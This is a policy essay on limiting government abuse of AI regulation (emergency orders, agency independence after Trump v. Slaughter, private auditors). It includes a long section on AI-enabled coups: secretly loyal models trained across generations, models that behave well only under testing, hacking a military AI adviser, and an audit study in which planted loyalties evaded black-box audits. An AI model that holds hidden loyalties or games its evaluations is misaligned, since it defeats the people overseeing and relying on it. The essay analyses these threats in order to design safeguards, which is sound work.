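An expiry date addresses Hanson's worry that a temporary restriction will last for as long as officials say they are concerned, but the Patriot Act of 2001 shows that an expiry date achieves little alone. Sixteen of the Act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The power over business records kept an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times while the government's interpretation of it was still secret, so the public debate missed this central issue. The power lapsed in March 2020. Legislators can't judge a power unless they know how officials have used it, so an AI law should require a public account of every use before the vote on renewal.

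Emergency orders need much shorter limits, and the most important choice is what happens if the legislature does nothing. In the United States, a national emergency can continue without action by Congress, because the president can declare one and renew it each year without anyone's consent. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president couldn't veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes invalid. Ending one against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep it going. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

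France has the opposite default. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the government's state of emergency could last only 12 days unless parliament extended it by law. Parliament extended it six times, for almost two years, and then made several of the emergency powers permanent, which suggests that frightened legislators are not a strong check. The French default is still better for AI, because a president who wanted to keep a model switched off would have to win a vote. Under the American default, he could keep it off unless two-thirds of each house voted against him. The risk of the French default is that a deadlocked legislature lets a necessary order lapse.

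Time limits can also force an agency to act. Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect automatically when an AI agency misses a deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards in stages, and any waste without a standard by the deadline could no longer go to a landfill. Companies that would normally have lobbied for delay now wanted the agency to finish, and it met the main deadlines. But some of the work was faulty, and an appeals court struck down parts of the last set of standards in 1992. The method blocks neglect, such as leaving an agency with too few staff to write the rules. But anyone who likes the default has a reason to cause delay, so the default should be something neither companies nor officials want.

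### Separating those who test, decide and judge

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges them in its own hearings and sues them in court. It does this under more than 80 statutes, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In an AI agency built this way, a hostile head could write a rule with one company in mind, find that company in breach and reject its appeal. If separate bodies did these jobs, targeting a company this way would require all of them to cooperate.

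When authority is divided, each handover between bodies takes time, and one body that can't act can block the whole process. In 1970 Congress gave workplace safety rules and inspections to one agency and appeals to a separate three-member commission. In April 2023 the commission was down to one member, too few to decide cases, and appeals went unresolved for more than two years. An official who wanted an AI order to last could deliberately block appeals against it by leaving seats empty. A law could prevent this by sending appeals to an ordinary court whenever the appeal body can't hear them.

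Kornbluh would also give an AI agency its own source of money, so that Congress and the companies that lobby it couldn't withhold its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similarly draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. A fixed sum that arrives automatically is safer than one the director has to request.

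Requiring officials to publish their reasons adds hours, not weeks, to their work and makes retaliation harder to hide, but they can still invent the reasons. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court concluded in 2019 that he had contrived this reason, but it could do so only because the lawsuits had uncovered an unusual amount of evidence about how he made the decision.

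These limits restrain officials who do too much. To counter officials who protect a friend's company by doing nothing, Kornbluh proposes letting citizens sue, as environmental laws do, along with state attorneys general, who already enforce the federal law on children's online privacy. Citizens' suits would often fail because federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and someone who fears that a model will cause a disaster next year hasn't suffered one. Attorneys general would probably be more useful because they can sue on behalf of their residents.

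But letting 50 state attorneys general enforce the law also creates more opportunities for abuse. Suppose each has a 2% chance in any year of suing an AI company out of spite. The chance that at least one does so is about 64%. If each has an 80% chance of ignoring a genuine violation, the chance that all 50 ignore it is about one in 70,000. Both figures assume that the attorneys general decide independently, which members of the same party often don't. State enforcement therefore guards very well against neglect but poorly against harassment. The children's privacy law reduces the risk of harassment by requiring a state to notify the FTC, which may then join the case. An AI law could copy this and let states seek fines but not shutdowns.

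### What is left of an independent agency

For 90 years Congress also had a simpler device, the independent commission, whose members a president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he could. Its argument runs as follows:

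1. The Constitution gives all executive power to the president.
2. Officials use executive power when they write binding rules for companies, judge companies in their own hearings or sue on the government's behalf.
3. The president can't be responsible for officials he is unable to dismiss.
4. He may therefore dismiss the heads of any agency that does these things, without giving a reason.

Kornbluh mentions a proposal to model an AI regulator on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If that regulator could block models or fine their developers, the president could now almost certainly remove its commissioners at will.

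The majority had a serious point about accountability, since voters know whom to blame when one elected person is in charge. Independence can also protect the wrong people. The 1935 precedent that the Supreme Court overruled arose when President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his concurrence that Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated shortly before he joined it. Three dissenting justices replied that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good as well as on who is in office.

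Gorsuch agreed with the result, but the consequences alarmed him. Presidents now control all the agencies, so a company that survives an investigation by one may still face a hostile rule from a second and a hearing before a third. He also noted that Congress can give an agency a power by a simple majority, but a president who likes the power will veto any attempt to take it back. Career staff offer less protection than they did, because the administration has made tens of thousands more government workers easier to fire.

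The Federal Reserve is an exception that an AI agency probably can't copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the governors' protection on the same day, by five votes to four, and required notice and a hearing before a president removes one. The exception rests on the history of the early national banks, and an AI agency has no such history. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* explains that the majority declined to define good cause for dismissal. Even the governors, then, can't be sure of their jobs.

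The Supreme Court left two other questions open. One concerns bodies that only investigate and inform, and the other concerns specialised courts. That suggests where Congress might still find some independence:

| Task | Possible home | Can the president dismiss those in charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Write binding rules and issue orders | A department or commission | Yes |
| Test models and publish the results | A body that reports to Congress | Perhaps not; the Court left this open |
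| Hear a first appeal | A specialised court, like the Tax Court | The Court left this open |
| Hear a final appeal | The ordinary federal courts | No |

Testers with no power to issue orders may be harder for a president to control than a regulator with that power. This is a good reason to move the testing centre out of the Commerce Department.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists procedures that Congress can still require, such as a quorum or a supermajority vote. On a five-member commission with at most three members from one party, requiring four votes would give the other party a veto. But the president can fire that party's members, and by the time of the ruling the FTC had only two commissioners left. To preserve the veto, the rule must therefore require four votes even when seats are empty. A president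 who fired his opponents would then leave the commission unable to act, which would prevent unjust orders but also necessary ones.

The Supreme Court has been more helpful to people who distrust regulators on the question of judicial deference to agencies. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a fisheries rule, ended the practice of accepting any permissible agency interpretation of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. If a secretary claimed that "catastrophic risk" covered a chatbot that insults the president, a judge would not have to defer to that interpretation.

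Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy, so a secretary who says that tests show a danger has more freedom than one who redefines "danger". Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, and a phrase such as "as determined by the Secretary" would remove much of the protection. The drawback for safety is that a regulator can no longer rely on a broad reading of an old law to cover a danger nobody foresaw. Congress also exempted export controls from the general statute on judicial review, which the ruling interprets, so the ruling might not have helped Anthropic in June.

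### A new agency, or the laws that already exist?

Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency partly because the White House improvises without one. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call actions such as the June export order "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rulemaking. Kornbluh admits that agencies suffered from capture and slow procedures even before the Court weakened them. She would write clear duties for companies into the statute and require the agency to perform specific tasks.

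Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, worries about the new Congress's appetite for heavy-handed AI rules. Any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, and he sees this as an opportunity for light rules that address the core concerns. Some industry leaders go further, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

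The argument for light rules has been stronger since June, because any power Congress gives to an agency now goes to the president too, and Gorsuch's ratchet makes it hard to take back. But existing law also gives the president broad powers. The FTC can already define and punish "unfair or deceptive" practices, which could mean almost anything, and a president who wanted to hurt an AI company would find that more useful than a list of three dangers. Existing law also tends to apply only after the damage is done. Kornbluh's statutory duties are the better compromise, because companies can obey clear rules and judges can enforce them without giving the president or an agency much discretion.

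Light federal rules would be worse if they also prevented states from making their own. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Radical Optionality* argues that Congress should override state laws only after it has settled its own approach to the same problem, as it has done with earlier technologies. A ban before then would probably leave a regulatory gap that Congress is too slow to fill.

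### Knowledge now, powers later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote *Radical Optionality* for people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. They think AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what the dangers or the best rules will be. They would therefore avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth the money.

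Most of their measures would give the government information and expertise. Companies would report their safety tests and incidents, employees could warn officials about dangers without losing their jobs, and agencies would hire far more experts. The burden can be small; they say the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months.

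One objection is that a bad successor inherits whatever a good government builds. The essay leaves out wider emergency powers for this reason. It cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which officials used or threatened the kinds of action that one might want in a real emergency. It says its own measures improve a government's ability to protect people more than its ability to threaten them. This is mostly convincing for safety tests and whistleblowers, but less so for a large staff who know how every AI company works, because they could also help a president take one over. I would still prefer informed officials, because officials already have power under the Defense Production Act and ignorant ones would use it clumsily.

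Powers held in reserve are more dangerous than knowledge held in reserve. LawAI (2026) has drafted a clause for a rule that would take effect only when a condition was met. Its example is a ban on exporting risky models, which would start a month after the Commerce Secretary determined that an automated tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. The clause gives sceptics a delay and supporters a promise that the rule will come. LawAI admits that an unwilling administration could put off the decision. An eager one could make it too soon, and even an accurate tool would leave officials plenty of room for favouritism. If 5 of 1,000 models were risky, a tool with 1% error rates would flag about 15, of which 10 would be harmless.

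A dormant power can turn out badly, as it did in Germany. The Weimar constitution of 1919 let the president rule by decree in an emergency, but parliament could revoke his decrees. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the power to defend the republic against uprisings. When parliament revoked a decree in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued a new decree. In February 1933 Hitler's government used the same power to suspend civil liberties, and it never restored them.

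A legislature can reduce this risk by preparing strong powers without enacting them. It can draft the bill, hire the staff and agree on the evidence that would justify a vote. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, so a prepared AI bill could probably pass within weeks. Some AI emergencies would be over by then, so even a cautious law needs one small power that works within hours.

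### One shutdown order, from evidence to appeal

Larch is a hypothetical company whose model has 30 million users. In this example, the law lists three dangers, including AI agents breaking into computers. Testers who report to Congress give every leading model the same tests, the Commerce Department issues orders, and a federal court hears appeals.

| Time | What happens | What the step prevents |
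|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Testers report that Larch's model, while doing office work, broke into a copy of a hospital network in 4 of 50 trials. Larch, the department and Congress all receive the report. | Officials inventing or hiding evidence |
| 3 p.m. | Larch misses a six-hour deadline to fix the problem itself. | Orders against companies that are already acting |
| 6 p.m. | The secretary orders Larch to switch off the model's access to other computers, and publishes his reasons. | Shutting down more than the danger requires |
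| Thursday, 6 p.m. | The order lapses unless a judge has confirmed it. | Punishment by delay |
| Day 14 | The order lapses unless the judge extends it on new test results. | Orders that outlast the evidence |
| Day 60 | The order ends for good. Any further limit needs a rule for all similar models. | Singling out one company |

At the hearing on Thursday morning, Larch argues that breaking into a copy of a network is not the danger Congress meant. The judge decides this question of law herself and rejects the argument. On the facts she mostly defers to the testers, even though Larch's model broke in 4 times in only 50 trials, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Larch then points out that a rival's model broke in 3 times out of 50 and received no order. That difference is too small to justify treating the models differently, so the judge gives the secretary a day to restrict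 the rival too or explain why he hasn't. He restricts both. On day ten, a repaired version of Larch's model breaks in zero times out of 300, which puts its true rate below about 1%, and the secretary lifts the order on Larch.

The procedure took nine hours to stop a dangerous feature. If customers gave the model 10,000 comparable tasks a day and it behaved as it had in the test, it would have broken into about 300 networks in those nine hours. The law could let the secretary skip Larch's six hours when an attack is already under way, since Thursday's deadline would still apply.

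Suppose the secretary wants to punish Larch because its chief executive criticised the president. He could sign an order without a supporting report, and if the feature earns $5 million a day, Larch would lose $15 million before the order lapsed on Thursday. If he waited for a bad test result, he would have to restrict every company with a similar result, including the president's friends. He would probably look for another law to use, so the statute should prevent that, as the FRONTIER Act partly would.

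A secretary who likes Larch can ignore the report. Congress might try to make the testers' findings binding, but the testers answer to Congress, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that such officials can't carry out the law. The statute could instead require any company, including Larch, to switch off the feature if its model fails this test, and to keep it off until it fixes the problem. A state attorney general could then ask a judge to enforce this requirement without any federal official's help, though that would take days.

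If the secretary ignores the judge, a statute can provide no further check, and the outcome depends on whether the people who carry out his orders obey him or the court.

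## How rulers could use AI to seize power, and how to bind them

A president who defies a court still needs other people to carry out his orders, and they may refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the third in line obeyed. The outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office less than ten months later. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not take part, and the coup collapsed within three days.

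Refusing a ruler's orders doesn't always stop them from being carried out. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. AI could make refusal an even weaker check, because a ruler who has machines to do the work needs to persuade fewer people. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need.

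### Why a coup needs other people

Tom Davidson, who doubted that any country would use Plan A's off switch, studies these coups at Forethought, a research institute. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups normally work. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. A plotter therefore has to convince them that he has already won. He captures the radio station and announces that the generals support him, or he gathers the generals, tells them they have all agreed, and waits to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough, even if the rest prefer the old government, as long as they can't find out how many of their colleagues do too.

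A plotter who seizes power then has to run the country. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that returned power to civilians because too much of society would not cooperate. A head of state can also seize power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can stop him, as in Venezuela. To do this, he needs prosecutors, police and election officials. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that these officials have their own duty to obey the law but lack many of the president's legal protections. They may go to prison for carrying out an order that the president could give at little risk.

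### Three ways to do without them

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider future AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots in place of soldiers. They think such systems could let a small group do without human helpers in three ways.

A leader could have AI that is openly loyal to him, meaning only that its developer trained it to follow his orders. Suppose an army is hurrying to buy robot soldiers because a war seems close. The president insists that they obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority, so in some situations they will carry out his illegal orders. Davidson notes that military drones have never checked whether an order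 is legal, so the president could present his demand as normal practice.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty. For example, a company's chief executive could replace his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then order them to train the next generation to serve him secretly. That generation would train its successor the same way. Eventually the army could buy weapons that these systems designed. Its tests would find nothing wrong, but the weapons would obey the chief executive when he gave the signal.

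A few people could also seize power if they had far better AI than everyone else. They could use it to outmanoeuvre the courts and the opposition, hack army robots that share a software flaw, or build a secret force, which Davidson called "self-built hard power" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Raising an army is normally hard to hide because it takes many people a long time, but automated factories would need fewer people and less time. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow, partly because fewer companies will be able to afford to build it. Companies that use AI to do their research will also employ fewer people who know what their best models can do.

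### Who might try it

Heads of state, company executives and military officers could each try to seize power with AI, because each group starts with something a coup needs. A president has legal authority and can act openly, but he has to get hold of AI that private companies control. A chief executive already has the AI but has no right to command an army, so he must hide the fact that he is making the AI loyal to him. If someone keeps a copy of the model and invents a better test for hidden loyalties five years later, the plot will be discovered. He would also have to spread the loyalty through hundreds of different military systems, which Davidson thinks may prove too difficult.

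Officers have weapons, and some will have clearance to use the strongest hacking tools. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on. They use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded, as plotters use the radio station in Singh's account.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that executives might hold back because a company that can train a model to hide its loyalty should worry that the model is hiding a different one. Even a 5% chance of handing the world to an AI that nobody controls is a big risk for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could check the model with tests it had never taught the model to pass. But he agreed that this worry would make a company slower to push its AI into the army, where a plotter would need it.

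Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". He explained that a plot might have to clear two hurdles, with perhaps a 40% chance of clearing each, which makes 16%. He noticed while speaking that the total should be higher because presidents and companies offer separate routes. If there are two independent routes, the chance is about 29%. That is almost three times his original figure, so his estimate is evidence only that he takes the risk seriously. He thinks the danger is greater in China and Russia, whose rulers start with most of the power, and admitted that preventing it there sometimes feels hopeless.

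Some of the necessary capabilities exist in 2026. OpenAI's models were able to hack into Hugging Face, and the US government helps decide who can use Mythos 5, which is a mild form of exclusive access. AI writes most of the leading companies' code, though people still direct the research. Davidson recalled an experiment on Reddit in which AI-written comments ranked near the top percentile for persuasiveness. He expected AI to master political strategy later than coding, because nobody can quickly check whether a political plan works. No army has robots that can replace its soldiers. The case for worrying therefore rests on reasoning about systems that nobody has built, and no AI-enabled coup has happened that could test it.

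### One national project or several companies?

State oversight can prevent some of these plots and make others easier. Inspectors who see how a company trains its models might find a hidden loyalty in them, or learn that the chief executive is hiding a much stronger one. But if the government merges the companies into one national project, it removes the rivals who understand the technology well enough to expose a plot by the government itself.

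A congressional commission proposed a project like this in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares it with several competing projects. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

| Issue | One national project | Several companies | Main uncertainty |
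|---|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | Little, except between teams | More, though companies also compete to look safe and expose one another's faults | How well rules can restrain the race |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could give America a longer lead, and so time to slow down | Probably a shorter lead | China might pool its chips too |
| Theft of model weights | Fewer places to guard, with the government's best security | More places to guard | A single prize would attract stronger attacks |
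| Concentration of power | One group has the best AI and works closely with the president | Several groups have it and compete to sell it | Whether anyone could enforce limits on a single project |

Forethought calls the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It found no convincing plan to stop such a project from ignoring its own rules once it was powerful enough. The guess also depends on how dangerous AI itself is, and Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI with aims of its own below 10%. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher, and that racing between American companies causes most of it, could reasonably prefer a single project.

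How AI projects are designed may matter more than how many there are. Davidson told AXRP that a national project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the present arrangement, in which outsiders have little control over the companies, but that several well-regulated companies would probably be safer still. A national project could train and test the models and leave private companies to adapt and sell them. With several companies, a law could limit the leader's advantage by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much compute as its best one.

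*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a special division to plan for emergencies, including a power grab from inside the project. The plans would be useful, but a division that reported to the head of the project would be poorly placed to stop him from seizing power. An outside body would need its own access to the models.

Governments could also build AGI together, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 and gave up its veto in January 1948, when it badly needed American money. A foreign partner's veto over AI would likewise depend on the partner's bargaining position.

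### Machines that refuse illegal orders

If machines replace soldiers and officials, developers could train the machines to refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and called it "law-following AI". An AI agent would have to obey the law even when its owner or commander told it not to. For the most sensitive government uses, someone would have to verify that the agent does so before officials could use it.

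Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the law could give AI agents duties without making them legal persons, as Spain and Britain already do with some investment funds. It is much less certain that developers can make the agents comply, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that someone is testing it. Compliance is particularly hard to test in the case of coups, since testers can't easily stage a convincing one.

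An AI that follows the letter of the law will also exploit its loopholes. LawAI, which helped develop the proposal, concedes that clever AI will be good at finding them and that using them is legal by definition. Training an AI to follow the spirit of the law closes some loopholes, but the AI then has to judge what each law is for. Hernandez Delgado points out that this brings back the arguments about values that relying on the law was supposed to avoid.

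### Who decides what is illegal?

Rulers can often find a legal justification for what they want to do. Since 1807, a statute has let American presidents use troops against insurrections at home. In 1827 the Supreme Court ruled that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. Later judges have claimed some power to review such decisions, but a robot that has to act within minutes can't wait for a court to rule. Rulers can also change the law first. In Germany in 1933, a robot built to follow the law might well have enforced the decree that suspended civil liberties.

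Forethought considers three ways for AI to settle unclear cases:

- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. The writers might then have intentions that nobody else can see.
- It could follow the courts. If a supreme court baselessly claimed all power for itself, human soldiers would probably ignore the ruling, but a fully deferential machine would enforce it.
- It could interpret the text by itself. A plotter would then look for a loophole that nobody had anticipated.

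Davidson suggested a variation in which the AI predicts how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. This offers some protection when a ruler has filled the court with friends. But the AI, or whoever trained it, must then decide what good faith requires, and the ruler may have chosen the trainers as well.

Most coups succeed because most of the army does nothing, so military robots designed to do nothing whenever the law is unclear could help a plotter. Davidson thinks that if 10% of the robots secretly served a plotter and the other 90% stayed out of any constitutional crisis, the plotter would win. Some force, human or automated, has to be prepared to resist him.

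A strictly law-abiding army could also prevent changes that people later welcome. The American colonies left the British Empire illegally, and Filan wondered what an automated army should do if part of a country tried to secede today. Davidson replied that any way of training the army builds in some answer, so people should choose that answer carefully before they automate.

A simple ban avoids many of these arguments. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so a ruler who wanted to shoot protesters would still need human soldiers. A machine can apply this ban without working out which side has the better constitutional argument. The country would be less able to use robots against a violent uprising, but that seems a minor loss while it still has a human army. Forethought also suggests an off switch that doesn't depend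 on the model's judgement. A ruler could still have someone retrain the robots, so changes to their software should need approval from several people who don't all answer to him.

### Finding hidden loyalties, and limiting the damage

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a deliberately planted loyalty. They trained small models to favour one politician in certain conversations and behave normally otherwise. When the auditors didn't know the politician's name, none of the questioning techniques reliably exposed the loyalty. When they knew the name, their best set of prepared questions exposed it in at most 17% of attempts. A search of the training data found planted examples even when they were rare, though with more false alarms. Frontier models are larger and a determined company could hide a loyalty better, but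 auditors would also have better tools.

An audit law should therefore give auditors the training data and code, as Forethought recommends, and not just let them test the finished model. A chief executive might falsify the records, but a company can make this harder by having different teams run different stages of training and by storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that any later change can be detected. Government auditors should have read-only access to everything, because an official who can alter a model can make it secretly loyal to the president.

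Using several suppliers limits the damage from a loyalty that auditors miss. But if ten suppliers each provide a tenth of the robots, a plotter at one of them would still control a tenth of the army, which might be enough to seize power. Davidson has a better idea, which is to put two companies' systems in every robot, one to control it and the other to shut it down if necessary. The plotter would then have to corrupt both. The second system could make the robots less reliable, though, and generals will soon demand its removal if it wrongly stops one lawful mission in a hundred.

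The suppliers must also be independent of one another. If they all used one company's AI to design their weapons, a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to every robot. The government also chooses its suppliers, so a president who can exclude a company over its terms, as the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, may end up with several suppliers that are all obedient.

One safeguard against exclusive access to the best AI is to share it more widely. Forethought proposes releasing models that are good at strategy to the public where possible, and otherwise giving them to company employees, auditors and legislators from every party. Hacking models would go first to the people who protect critical systems, and several public bodies would supervise AI that designs weapons. Each additional user could misuse a model or let a thief copy it, so fewer people should have access to the dangerous models. Publishing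 a model's weights would spread it furthest, but could not be undone. Access to a model also does little good without the chips to run it. An opposition party with the president's AI adviser but a thousandth of his compute would still be at a large disadvantage.

### Asking the legislature first

LawAI wants Congress to approve the government's riskiest AI systems before officials use them, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. If one system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of who runs the department. The process would work like this:

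1. Congress lists protected uses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military operations at home.
2. A law bans AI in those uses, with exceptions for narrow tools and for testing.
3. The president submits a particular system for approval, with its test results, its safeguards and a list of who may use it.
4. Congress passes an ordinary law that permits this system, perhaps for a limited time, and the ban still covers all others.

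LawAI gives the example of a system that searches purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications for signs of crime. If it found possible offences by 1% of 200 million adults, prosecutors would have two million cases to choose from and could take only a small fraction. A president could have them prosecute his opponents, and the abuse would be hard to prove because many of the defendants would be guilty.

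The plan's main strength is that the ban continues if Congress does nothing. Normally a president can veto an attempt to take a power away from him, which was Gorsuch's worry. Under this plan he would need a new law to gain the power, so a veto wouldn't help him. But passing the ban would require a president's signature or two-thirds of both houses, which will be easier to get before any president depends on such systems.

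LawAI accepts that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical knowledge, so a useful fraud detector might wait years for approval. LawAI would therefore give Congress its own AI research office, with separate staff for each party so that the minority would have experts too. The office would add expertise but do little about the gridlock. A more serious weakness is that the plan would restrain a president much less if his party controlled Congress and did as he said, because he might then get whatever he asked for. Officials and suppliers who broke the ban would face criminal penalties, but the president directs the prosecutors and can issue pardons.

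### When fear of a coup becomes an excuse

Warnings about AI-enabled coups could help someone stage one. A president who believes the warnings might conclude that somebody will control the decisive AI and that it should be a friend of his. He could appoint allies to supervise the AI companies, force out executives he distrusts and speed up the race with China, and describe all of it as protection against a coup. An AI regulator would make this easier by giving him posts to fill.

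One reply is that only one small group can win such a contest, so nearly everyone who joins it will lose. Allies also change sides. Vladimir Putin let Yevgeny Prigozhin build up a private army, and in June 2023 it marched towards Moscow. Forethought adds that while people don't yet know who will be able to seize power, all of them, including powerful leaders, have a reason to make sure that nobody can.

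The argument is weaker for a president who is already ahead, because he knows quite well who would be able to seize power. But it should persuade the people he still needs, because once he has an automated army and civil service, he can replace his closest supporters as easily as anyone else. Generals and executives who help him build them are giving up their own protection. They can also test his motives by asking whether he would let the opposition choose some of the supervisors and see everything they find.

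## Private regulators, auditors and legal liability

A president who can't appoint the people who check AI companies will find it harder to use those people against his critics. Several proposals would therefore move most of this work from government agencies to licensed private regulators, auditors, courts and insurers. The state would keep some power under every proposal, because someone has to make the companies cooperate. The proposals also carry the risk that the companies will end up controlling whoever checks them.

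### A market in regulators

The most developed version comes from Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then also affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into rules for AI. Industry bodies have more of the knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk is acceptable. Their plan divides the work as follows:

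1. The government decides what result it wants. This could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private firms apply for licences to regulate, and each must show that its methods achieve the result.
3. The government makes AI companies buy regulation from a licensed firm, but lets them choose which one.
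4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its customers and penalises violations.
5. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the result.

Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will lead private regulators to build better tools. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and checks them for problems. They also expect private regulators to hold licences in many countries. This could help them resist political pressure, because a regulator with customers in Europe and Asia would still have business if it lost its American licence.

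An official who wanted to hurt an AI company would have to work through its private regulator, and the company could switch to another. But the official could threaten the regulator's licence, and if there were only three regulators, closing one would frighten the other two. A law could reduce this risk by letting the government withdraw a licence only for published failures that a judge had reviewed.

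*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also proposes a national register of frontier models, which would give the state a more direct power. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested each model, but wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought AI services would face penalties if they didn't check that the model was registered. The government could then stop a model's use quickly by suspending its registration, which is why Hadfield calls registration an "off-switch". This power would be as open to abuse as any other shutdown power.

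Judging private regulators by their results is difficult when the result is a rare disaster. Suppose a careful regulator's customers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, while a careless regulator's customers each have a 3% chance, and each regulator has five customers. After ten years, there is a 39% chance that the careful regulator has had at least one accident and a 22% chance that the careless one has had none. The government could easily close the wrong firm. It would learn more by giving both regulators models with planted flaws and counting how many each found.

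### Compulsory audits so far

Lawmakers have mostly tried parts of this idea. Since July 2023, New York City has made employers who use automated hiring tools pay for a yearly independent audit for bias and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in hiring decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A law on AI audits should therefore let someone other than the company decide whether the company is covered.

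California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, was closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. The state would have chosen private bodies to certify AI developers, but certification was voluntary, and the reward was some protection against lawsuits. For people who worry about capture, this was a poor reward, because a company that found a lenient certifier would also have made it harder for courts to correct the certifier's mistakes. The bill stalled. Governor Newsom's November 2026 report proposes that the state license auditors and make their audits compulsory.

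The White House accord of 29 September relies on audits that no law requires. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists independent audits and strong internal controls as its main elements. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six signatories agreed in December that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might check, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

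Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work. Her question is still a good one, because under the accord a company can hire its own auditor and can usually replace it.

### A regulator that the companies pay for

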